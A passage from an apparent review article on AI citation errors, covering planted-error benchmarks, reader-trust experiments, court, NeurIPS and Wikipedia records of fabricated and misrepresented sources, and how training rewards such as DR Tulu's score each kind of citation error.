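The researchers also found 17 genuine errors in the old briefs when they checked apparent false alarms. One brief had "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, another had volume 216 for volume 276, and a third gave a pinpoint citation one page too early. These errors are smaller than most of the planted ones, but they show that citations a test treats as sound can contain errors, so some apparent false alarms are correct detections.

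*Is this Citation on Point?* does not claim that its swaps match the errors in real drafts. Its medium errors do look much like those of search-based systems, whose typical error is to cite a source on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. Verma first tried having a language model write subtler errors, but it often altered text that belonged to other citations, so Verma used mechanical swaps.

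### Misreported research findings

Mechanical swaps can't produce a dropped qualifier or a correlation presented as a cause, so tests of distortion need someone to write the errors. The main collection is MisciteBench, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, built from one paper in each of 254 research fields. A language model read each paper and wrote 25 false citing sentences, and a second model and human experts checked them. The result is 6,350 examples in five equal categories:

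- The reader can't trace the reference, or it credits the wrong authors.
- The source is poor evidence, for example because the journal has retracted it.
- The sentence distorts, invents or reverses what the source reports.
- The sentence applies a correct finding to the wrong population or setting.
- The sentence overstates the evidence, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.

The last three are distortions on the scale, so MisciteBench could show which kind of distortion checkers miss most often. Some examples conflict with a single passage, while others require the reader to combine the result with limitations given elsewhere in the paper. Each example also comes with a corrected sentence, which testers could use to measure false alarms.

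Li and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on memory. They gave several strong models only the title, authors, venue and year of each candidate paper and asked ten questions that required the full text. They kept a paper only if every model got all ten wrong. The legal tests had no such filter, and many of their cases are famous.

Support checking was already hard in earlier tests, which used less demanding material. In 2023, Yue and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from New Bing, and it was about 85% accurate. They warned that the result might be biased because New Bing also ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) found that judging support was still very difficult for GPT-4 and for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task.

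### Sources behind paywalls

A checker can't detect that a citation distorts a source if it can't read the source. Planted-error tests mostly avoid this problem by supplying the sources or choosing freely available ones. In LePhantomCite, about 10% of the citations in the original briefs had no entry in CourtListener, often because they used a commercial database's numbering. Liu and colleagues planted no errors in these citations, so the missing cases could raise the false-alarm rate but not lower the catch rate. The catch rate would probably be lower on a real brief, where some errors would involve cases the checker couldn't read.

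The test excerpts included 132 sound citations that CourtListener didn't list. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The weaker models seemed to treat a missing entry as proof of fabrication, while GPT-5 often looked for the case elsewhere, such as in other filings that cited it. People who represent themselves in court also have trouble checking cases that CourtListener doesn't list, because commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search.

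Li and colleagues propose a way to check a claim that cites a paywalled paper without reading the paper. Their system collects open-access papers that cite the same source, groups what they attribute to it, and compares the consensus with the claim. Papers influential in their field count for more, and the system gives no verdict if there is too little evidence or the papers disagree. This should work best for a famous paper's main result. It is much less useful for a recent paper that few people have cited, or for a detail that nobody else mentions. It could also approve a popular misreading, because authors who copy each other's citations will agree even when the source doesn't support them.

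## Experiments on what readers notice

Automated checkers have instructions to look for errors, but people who read an AI answer usually just want the answer, and many never look at its sources. Two experiments from March 2024 tested whether bad citations change how much people trust an answer, and later studies recorded how often people open the sources.

### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed each of 4,927 American adults answers to nine search queries, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from the Google feature now called AI Overviews. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score.

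One group of 814 people saw the AI answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same answers with clickable links. The links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The people who saw links also took a second test using seven of the nine queries. For each person, Li and Aral picked three of the seven answers at random and showed a version of each with one bad link. The bad link was broken in five of the answers and led to a working but irrelevant page in the other two. Bad links lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is within the range of chance, and made no measurable difference to sharing.

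The evidence is better for broken links than for irrelevant ones. For all bad links together, given the margin of error, a loss of more than about 0.05 points is unlikely, so bad links probably kept at least half of the trust that links add. The estimate for irrelevant links comes from only two queries, and its margin of error includes a loss of 0.14 points, which would more than cancel the trust that links add.

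Participants had some opportunity to notice the bad links. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.33 more clicks per page than those who didn't. If all the extra clicks were on links, participants clicked about one link for every three answers. But only one link in each altered answer was bad, so many of those clicks would have been on good links. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed bad links even in that answer.

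Unchanged trust doesn't prove that nobody noticed, however. Someone who finds a dead link may assume the page has moved and still believe the answer, which may well be true.

### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The citations were numbers in the text, and readers could hover over a number to see the web address.

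Some participants got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. These pages were on roughly the right topic, but they could still be silent sources, because the program looked for them only after the chatbot had written the answer. Other participants got random citations, which were irrelevant sources because they were links the program had found for other people's questions.

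Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones but still 0.13 points higher than no citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their data support this only weakly. Given the number and spread of the ratings, the 0.13-point gain has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

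Participants inspected the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. Inspecting a citation meant hovering over its number long enough to see the address, which takes much less effort than reading the page. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 inspected at least one. Answers whose random citations they inspected had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. This difference could be due to chance, so people no longer trusted an answer more for having random citations once they had inspected one.

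People inspected citations so rarely that inspection probably doesn't explain all of the 0.27-point drop in average trust with random citations. If trust fell only when people inspected the citations, it would have had to fall by about 2.7 points each time. But the inspected answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Inspection therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the drop, and some of the rest may be due to chance differences between the people in the two groups.

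### Why the two results may differ

The most obvious difference between the experiments is how much effort it took to spot a bad citation. Someone who asked Ding's chatbot about the Moon and hovered over a citation might have seen the address of a recipe site, and would have known at once that something was wrong. Li and Aral's participants had to click on a link to discover that it was broken.

Errors were also more concentrated in Ding's experiment. People in the random group got only random citations for all ten of their questions, while Li and Aral changed one link in each of three answers. Ding's participants also chose their own questions, so they may have had a better idea of what a relevant source would look like.

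The results may not conflict. Ding and colleagues tested irrelevant sources, whereas most of Li and Aral's bad links were broken. Li and Aral's estimate for irrelevant links is too imprecise to rule out a drop almost as large as the one Ding and colleagues found, relative to the spread of the ratings. Both experiments are consistent with a small loss of trust from irrelevant sources, but neither measures it well.

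### How often people open the sources

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with the help of a chatbot that cited web pages. Each person used a version that displayed sources in one of four ways: in a list that opened on request, on cards that popped up when the mouse hovered over a citation, in a footer below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. He and Liu didn't plant any errors, so their results concern only how often people looked at the sources.

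| Display | Citations shown per person | Times each person opened a source | Openings per 100 citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 26.5 | 4.5 | 17 |
| Sidebar | 26.9 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Footer | 25.7 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Hover cards | 26.4 | 1.2 | 5 |

Ordinary users may well open fewer sources than these participants, who had watched a video on how to view the sources and had to cite at least four of them in the essay. People with hover cards opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them. The cards showed each page's title, site and a short extract, and people presumably thought that was enough to cite the page.

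Participants opened the most sources when the display showed the least about them. In the sidebar, where details about the sources were always visible, they moved the mouse over source cards 33 times on average but rarely clicked. Skimming the cards could expose an irrelevant source, but probably not one that is on topic and doesn't address the claim. The display had no clear effect on how much people trusted the chatbot.

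People who check an answer often ignore its citations. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. The answers came with working links, and a button next to the chatbot opened a web search. Participants knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they visited.

The extension recorded visits to ordinary web pages on all six questions for 82 participants and on none of the questions for 63. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people looked elsewhere. They were more likely to do so if they distrusted chatbots in general or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

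These people were therefore checking the claim rather than the citation. A separate search can show that a claim is false, but not that a true claim has a fabricated source or that the cited page never mentions it. People often failed to catch even false claims, and when the chatbot was wrong, those who visited more web pages were not measurably more likely to answer correctly.

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eye movements of 36 people as they used search pages with an AI overview above ten ordinary results. On average, participants spent 27 seconds on the overview and 15 seconds on all the results together, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. The researchers had removed the reference links from the overviews for technical reasons, so the study can't show how much attention citations get. It does show that the overview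 takes time people might otherwise have spent on the sources.

### What people find when they look

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot with six participants, is the only one of these studies to measure whether people detected a planted bad source after opening it. Sohn, Hong and Park asked participants quiz questions and gave them a chatbot's answer, with a button to view its source. Half of the sources supported the answer, and half were working links to unrelated pages. Participants who opened the source accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

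This suggests that people usually recognise an irrelevant source once they see it. The exact figures are weak evidence, because the reported rates imply that participants accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only about 62% of those with a matching source they hadn't opened. Participants couldn't tell the two apart without opening the source, so the gap must come from chance or from how the researchers calculated the averages.

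In real work, sources are seldom so plainly unrelated. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud as they used chatbots for tasks from their own research. Several received sources that fit the question by title or description but not in content. One said of such a paper, "I wouldn't know that until I really checked the paper". Another received fabricated references in a convincing academic format, and discovered that one was fake when it did not appear on the linked page or in Google Scholar.

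Checking the content of a source was harder. Some participants searched for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased the source. One searched for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". A less patient reader might have wrongly concluded that the source didn't cover the topic.

Participants' prior knowledge affected both whether they checked a source and what they found. They tended to open a source when a claim clashed with something they knew. Some accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although readers are least likely to notice distortions of such papers. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked a quotation, found it broadly correct and did not check the next two.

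Six of the 16 pointed out inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it "doesn't matter". It may not have mattered for that person's purpose, but the example shows why a measure of trust can miss errors that people have seen.

### Checking and detecting

A reader who relies on the citation to find an error has to look at it and then recognise the problem. The chance of catching the error is therefore:

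chance of catching it = chance of checking the citation × chance of detecting the error once checked

Ding's participants inspected the citations of 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.77%. If they had recognised every error they looked at, they would have caught 9.77% of the bad citations. Sohn's pilot suggests that detection is imperfect even when the source is unrelated, since participants who opened such a source still accepted 16% of the answers instead of 58%, a reduction of 72%. If that is roughly the detection rate, readers would catch about 7% of bad citations (0.0977 × 0.72).

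The formula leaves out errors that readers spot without looking at the source. A cardiologist may know that a claim about a drug is wrong before reaching the citation. Such knowledge helps only when the claim itself is wrong, so it does not help readers detect a fabricated source cited for a true finding.

The grades differ most in how easy they are to detect once a reader checks the source, since a missing paper is much easier to recognise than a dropped qualifier. Before checking, readers generally can't tell a fabricated source from a distorted one, because both appear as the same small number or link. They should therefore be about equally likely to check every grade, except when a claim looks suspicious enough to prompt a check.

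How readers check a source also affects what they notice. Ding's 9.77% measures how often people saw a source's address, which can reveal an irrelevant source but gives almost no indication of whether a page on the right topic contains the claim. For the later grades, the share of sources that people open and read is more relevant. Participants in He and Liu's study spent roughly 15 to 20 seconds on a source each time they opened one. That may be enough time to notice that a source is irrelevant, but not that a long paper on the right topic lacks the claim.

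The table shows how the two factors combine. The detection rates are invented for illustration.

| Grade | Detected once checked | Caught per 1,000 errors if readers check 10% | Caught per 1,000 errors if readers check 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | 95% | 95 | 475 |
| Irrelevant source | 80% | 80 | 400 |
| Silent source | 40% | 40 | 200 |
| Subtle distortion | 20% | 20 | 100 |

Readers who check one citation in ten miss at least 905 of every 1,000 errors, whatever the grade. The grade matters much more for people who check often, as some professional reviewers and editors do. For casual readers, the largest gains would have to come from checking more citations.

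Wording may encourage readers to open sources. In Sohn's pilot, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. Li and Aral highlighted uncertain statements in colour, which lowered trust by 0.16 points, but participants also spent about five seconds less on each answer. Those answers had no links, so doubtful readers could not open a source. Warnings on every answer would probably lose their effect as people got used to them, though neither study tested this.

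### Which grades researchers have tested on readers

These experiments planted errors from only the easier end of the scale.

| Grade | Planted in these experiments? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Only as broken links (Li and Aral) | No measurable change in trust |
| Corrupted reference | No | |
| Misattribution | No | |
| Irrelevant source | Yes (Li and Aral; Ding and colleagues; Sohn and colleagues) | No measurable change in the first, less trust in the second, and fewer accepted answers in the third once people had opened the source |
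| Silent source | No | |
| Partial support | No | |
| Distortion | No | |

A broken link is an imperfect stand-in for a fabricated source. None of these experiments tested whether an invented paper with believable authors and a journal name is more convincing than a broken link, or easier to expose with a quick search.

Li and Aral come closest to comparing degrees of citation failure within a single study, since they analysed broken and irrelevant links separately. But the two kinds of link appeared with different queries, so any difference between them could have come from the topics. A proper comparison would show different readers the same claim, varying only the kind of citation error. It would also record separately whether readers opened the source and whether they reported a problem, because trust ratings combine the two.

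Li and Aral's materials accidentally contained two distortions. Google's answer on how often adults need vaccines limited the recommendation for a booster every ten years to people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Its answer on government policies to fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, and cited an article about fighting *deflation*. Li and Aral left both answers out of their comparison of good and bad links because they had no sound version to compare them with, but they tested each answer with and without its links. The links had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer, but they raised trust in the inflation answer, even though the cited article's title was enough to show that something was wrong.

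## What courts, reviewers and Wikipedia editors catch and miss

Courts, conferences and Wikipedia editors keep records of bad citations from real work, where nobody planted the errors. Some of these records list only the errors that someone happened to catch, and those are mostly fabricated sources. Others come from people who checked every item in a set. The one large review of Wikipedia articles found few fabricated sources but a great many real sources that did not contain the claims they were cited for.

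### A database of court decisions

The largest list is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court and tribunal decisions worldwide. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. Some entries are judgment calls because a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The database is not meant to cover every fake citation that reaches a court.

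The database had 719 entries when Social Science Space published *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) in January. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, puts the total at 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Charlotin sorts the errors into four main categories. The table shows the count for each category in 50 consecutive Charlotin entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025. A decision can appear in more than one row.

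| Category | Meaning | Closest grade | Decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case, statute or exhibit does not exist | Fabricated source | 39 |
| Misrepresented | The authority is real but does not say what the party claims | Silent source or distortion | 21 |
| False quotes | The quoted words are not in the authority | Silent source or distortion | 15 |
| Outdated | The party relied on repealed law | None; the source lacks authority | 2 |

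Fifty decisions is a small sample, but the share with a misrepresented authority is 42%, the same as in the whole database.

The "misrepresented" category does not separate silent sources from distortions. Liu and colleagues, who built the LePhantomCite test, give an example from a Pennsylvania defamation case. A lawyer wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasized that plaintiffs must show the precise defamatory content of a statement. The opinion doesn't discuss that question, so it is a silent source. A brief that reversed the court's holding would also count as "misrepresented".

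Of the 21 decisions with a misrepresented authority, 16 also had a fabricated one, and 2 had only misrepresentation. Perhaps people who file AI text without reading it tend to get both kinds of error. Finding a fabricated case may also prompt judges to read the other citations more closely. If so, many briefs that misrepresent real cases but invent none will never reach the database.

### Mata v. Avianca

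Charlotin's best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca*, includes several grades of citation failure. In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief for a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin records 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresented cases. News reports usually mention only the fabricated cases.

The invented cases exposed the brief. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

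Castel attached a copy of one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the sanctions order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis then imported its full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Both companies replaced the text with an image within days. Before then, a lawyer who searched for a phrase from the opinion might have concluded that it was real.

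### Who finds the errors in court

Lawyers have a good reason to look up their opponents' citations, since a fake one can discredit the whole brief. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) covers 114 American decisions from the database that involved lawyers. In each, opposing counsel or the court had identified the errors. About 90% of the firms responsible were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers.

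This kind of checking is weaker when one side has no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, who often can't afford commercial legal databases.

An error also has to appear in a written decision before anyone can list it, and compilers don't all find the same decisions. By early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis had put its warning about unverifiable citations on 889 cases and Westlaw had put its own on 797.

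### Sanctions

The database allows only a rough comparison of sanctions by category. In the November sample, 18 decisions involved fabricated authorities and no other kind of error, and 8 of those list a consequence, such as a warning or a fine. Another 16 involved both fabricated and misrepresented authorities, and 12 of those list a consequence. This difference does not show that courts punish misrepresentation more heavily, because lawyers were responsible in 10 of the 16 mixed cases but only 4 of the other 18, and courts tend to expect more of lawyers than of people representing themselves.

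Misrepresentation alone can have serious consequences. In one of the two decisions that involved only misrepresentation, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer for misrepresenting three cases. The other decision, from Cologne, involved a person without a lawyer, and the entry lists no penalty.

The number of errors does not reliably predict the penalty. Charlotin's entry for *Fora Financial v. Teona Ostrov* lists one fabricated case, one false quotation and one misrepresented case, and the lawyer received no sanction. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, Charlotin lists four fabricated cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases, with a $6,000 penalty. The penalty in *Mata* was $5,000, although that case had more errors in total.

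How people respond when someone challenges their citations seems to matter more. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, which the court called a coverup. Penalties and fees in that case came to $110,204, the largest total Vaquill found in an American case involving a lawyer.

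Most sanctions are much milder. Among the first 719 entries, Social Science Space found warnings in about 28% and fines in about 19%, and most of the American fines were under $5,000. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches of the entries.

### Citations that passed peer review

Peer reviewers have less reason than opposing counsel to look for fake citations, and many reach publication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 faulty citations from 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The detection company GPTZero had found the citations by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with its software, and its staff had then checked each one. Three to five reviewers had read each paper and missed these errors.

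| Ansari's category | Citations | What is wrong | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No detail matches a real work | Fabricated source |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real details mixed with false ones | Corrupted reference or fabricated source |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier leads to a different paper | Usually a fabricated source |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | Unfilled text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | Depends on whether the other details identify a real work |
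| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A believable title that nobody has used | Fabricated source |

Some of the 100 citations refer to real works. One, to a paper on a reasoning test called MuSR, counts as a corrupted reference because it leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds a false one and names the wrong conference.

Ansari's main finding is that all 100 citations failed in more than one way, which supposedly explains how they got past reviewers. I don't find this convincing, because the method gave every citation a primary and a secondary category, which almost guaranteed a rate of 100%. The most common secondary category, semantic hallucination (63 citations), means little more than that the made-up title sounded right. One person did all the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

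A better explanation is that few reviewers checked the citations. The placeholder name "Firstname Lastname" is easy to spot, yet it got through. GPTZero also found more than 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and reviewers had given some of those papers an average score of 8 out of 10.

Authors sometimes pass errors on to one another. One of the invented NeurIPS references had already appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. Ansari suggests that a language model learned it from there, although the NeurIPS paper's authors could have copied it themselves. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix in 16 papers. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts many conference reviews. Authors who used the button would have had no obvious reason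 to check the title.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compares papers from before and after the arrival of chatbots, using the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. The researchers called a citation mysterious if its title was not at the cited location and they couldn't find it with a web search. They checked by hand every reference that a program couldn't match exactly.

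They found no mysterious citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. The share of affected papers ranged from under 2% to nearly 6%, depending on the conference. Some of the 38 reworded real titles by the listed authors, which makes them closer to corrupted references. They also found 46 citations, all from 2025, in which most of the listed authors were wrong. This count overlaps with the first because it includes every citation to a completely untraceable work.

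All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the affected authors said they had used it for citations. The contrast between the two years makes AI the likely cause of most of the errors, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular one.

One otherwise untraceable journal article turned up on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers. Its figures were empty and it had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same account has since posted about 40 similar papers. An existence check that accepted any web page with the right title would have passed this citation.

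### What reviewers say they check

*GhostCite* also surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses, mainly from people in AI and computer security. Only 30 respondents answered the questions for reviewers, so the percentages for those questions are rough.

Of the 30 reviewers, 7 said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and 5 don't look at it. Only 2 frequently click links in the bibliography to see whether the papers exist. Four in five had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

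Reviewers who look at references most often look for missing related work. In the survey, 28 chose that answer, about 10 chose whether the papers exist, and about 10 chose whether their details are correct. None of the listed answers was about whether a cited paper supports the claim, so the survey can't show how often reviewers check that. They could hardly do so from the reference section, which lists the sources without the claims.

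The survey asked all respondents how they would react to errors in a paper they were reviewing. If the paper had one incorrect citation, such as a wrong year, 64.9% would mention it in their minor comments, 16.0% would ask for major revisions and 4.3% would reject the paper. If it had several incorrect or fake citations (for example, more than five), 59.6% would reject it immediately and 40.4% would ask for an explanation.

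The survey does not establish that reviewers forgive corrupted references and punish fabricated ones, because the second question changes both the number and kind of errors and groups "incorrect" references with "fake" ones. A reviewer might reject a paper with six fake references but only complain about one with six wrong years. The survey also did not ask about a single fake reference, although 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers had only one or two of the listed citations.

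Authors described their own work more favorably. Of the 84 who answered, 57% said they always check whether a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and another 24% said they do so most of the time. The researchers warn that people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. In the same survey, 41.5% admitted they had pasted a reference from the internet without checking it.

### Wikipedia articles checked against their sources

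Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. Its staff spot-checked new editors' citations after ChatGPT came out, mainly to make sure that the sources were real. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes a much more thorough check that staff made in 2025.

They first used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, to check all 3,078 articles their participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178. About half of the organization's staff then spent a month reviewing those articles and comparing the text with the cited sources.

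Only 7% of the articles (about 12) had any invented sources, though the reviewers had expected to find many. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. On the scale used here, these are mainly silent sources, although the reviewers did not count partial support or distortion separately.

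The earlier spot checks could not have exposed the problem, because the sources were real. Most of the edits that staff later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick reading. Other Wikipedia editors sometimes missed the problem too. When staff proposed deleting articles they considered beyond saving, some editors removed the proposals.

Because Pangram chose the articles, the two-thirds figure does not apply to Wikipedia as a whole, or even to the other 2,900 articles in the set, which nobody reviewed. Students also misread sources without AI, and without those other articles as a comparison, the review can't show how much more often the flagged articles failed. But Pangram judges prose rather than citations, so it had no direct reason to prefer articles whose sources don't contain the cited claims over articles with invented sources. The review is therefore better evidence about the mix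 of errors in AI-written text than about how common errors are overall.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) reports that Pangram now flags just over 10% of the content students add. The share peaked in spring 2025 and fell after the organization began training participants about AI and emailing them when Pangram flagged their work. Some of the decline could come from students getting better at disguising AI text. Wiki Education says it has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

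Staff now remove flagged text from live articles, and it can return only if the participant quotes the passage that supports each claim. Participants therefore have to check their own claims against the sources, and nobody has to prove that a chatbot wrote the text. English Wikipedia has also banned adding chatbot text since March 2026, except for translation and light copyediting.

### How selection reverses the ranking

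In the sample of court decisions, fabricated authorities outnumber misrepresented ones by 39 to 21. In the Wikipedia review, articles that failed verification outnumber those with fake sources by about ten to one. Much of this reversal is probably due to how errors came to be recorded in each case.

A list of caught errors depends on how common each kind is and on how easy it is to catch:

caught fabrications ÷ caught silent sources = (all fabrications ÷ all silent sources) × (catch rate for fabrications ÷ catch rate for silent sources)

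Suppose a year's court filings cite 100 fabricated sources and 900 silent ones, which are real but don't address the claim they are cited for. If lawyers and judges catch 80% of the fabrications but only 5% of the silent sources, the list of caught errors will contain 80 fabrications and 45 silent sources. Fabrications would make up 64% of that list but only 10% of all the errors.

The real catch rates in court are unknown, but the formula can be used to estimate the gap between them. If court filings had the same mix of errors as the flagged Wikipedia articles, fabrications would have to be caught at about 18 times the rate of misrepresentations to produce the ratio in the November sample. I would treat that figure as an illustration, because it compares court decisions with encyclopedia articles, and "misrepresented" is a broader category than silent sources.

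The underlying mix of citation failures probably differs between court filings and Wikipedia articles. Many court opinions are hard to find outside commercial databases, so a chatbot asked for a case may have to rely on memory, while encyclopedia topics usually have plenty of open web pages to cite. Court filings may therefore contain a larger share of fabrications, and selection would then explain only part of the reversal.

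In medicine, Baethge and Jergas pooled full checks of quotations and found errors in 16.9% of them, while even the higher estimates of invented references are well below 1%. These figures mainly cover human authors.

Charlotin's database also excludes errors that no court has connected with AI. An invented case makes people suspect a chatbot immediately. But lawyers were overstating real cases long before chatbots existed, so a judge who notices a misrepresented holding may treat it as ordinary bad advocacy and never mention AI. The database would then omit the error even though the judge had caught it.

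In the conference papers, GPTZero and Bienz and colleagues looked only for references that didn't match a real work. They therefore caught no accurate references that fail to support the claim, however many there were. Ansari acknowledges that the NeurIPS data would not include subtle misrepresentation.

The same effect can distort trends. Bienz and colleagues expect completely invented citations to disappear as models improve, partly because they couldn't get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Other audits suggest this is optimistic. But if it happens, lists of caught errors will get shorter even if the number of silent sources stays the same, and people may conclude that AI citations have become trustworthy. To check, somebody would need to read the sources cited in a random sample of filings or papers, including ones nobody has questioned.

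## How training rewards have scored each kind of error

Courts, reviewers and Wikipedia editors deal with bad citations after they appear, but developers can try to prevent them by training a language model on a reward that scores its citations. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

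The model learns only from differences between the scores its own answers receive, so the size of the score change from one error to another matters. If the program gives a distorted source the same score as a sound one, training does nothing to discourage distortion.

### From whole answers to single citations

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early system of this kind, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to cite. People compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which they would prefer. Each preference reflects the whole answer, so a clear answer with a badly supported claim can beat a clumsy one with sound citations.

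DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. The software let it quote only text that was on the page, so it couldn't make up evidence. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and DeepMind used their judgments in training. Raters judged the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual search questions and 67% of a set of questions from Reddit.

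*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single score with separate scores for correct answers, citation recall and citation precision. The citation scores came from an automatic grader like the one in ALCE. Because that grader outputs only yes or no, a source that supported half of a claim received no higher recall score than one that contradicted it.

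### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu* (first released in November 2025), trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write cited research reports. The model cites by attaching to a claim the identifier of a snippet, a piece of text that one of its searches returned.

A program computes the citation reward in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims and lists the identifiers that each claim cites.
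2. It calculates the resolving share, which is the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a snippet the model retrieved.
3. A judge model reads each claim with all its cited snippets joined together, and scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
4. The judge also scores the joined snippets as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0).
5. The program combines the two scores into an F1 for each claim, and averages the F1s over all claims.

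The formulas are:

F1 = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × resolving share

If both scores are 0, F1 is 0. A claim with no citation gets an F1 of 1 if the judge decides it doesn't need one, and 0 if the judge decides it does.

The relevance score makes almost no difference to F1, because snippets that support a claim are almost certainly relevant, and snippets that don't support it give an F1 of 0 whether or not they are relevant. Full support gives an F1 of 1. Partial support scores 0.5 but gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

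The table shows what each grade earns when the judge is right.

| Grade | F1 for the claim | Identifier resolves? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound citation | 1 | Yes |
| Fabricated source (an invented identifier) | Presumably 0 | No |
| Misattribution | 0 | Yes |
| Irrelevant source | 0 | Yes |
| Silent source | 0 | Yes |
| Partial support | 0.67 | Yes |
| Distortion | 0.67 or 0, depending on how much of the claim the judge accepts | Yes |

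Corrupted references are missing because the model writes only an identifier, and the software can fill in the author and title from the search result. A wrong identifier either matches nothing or leads to a different snippet.

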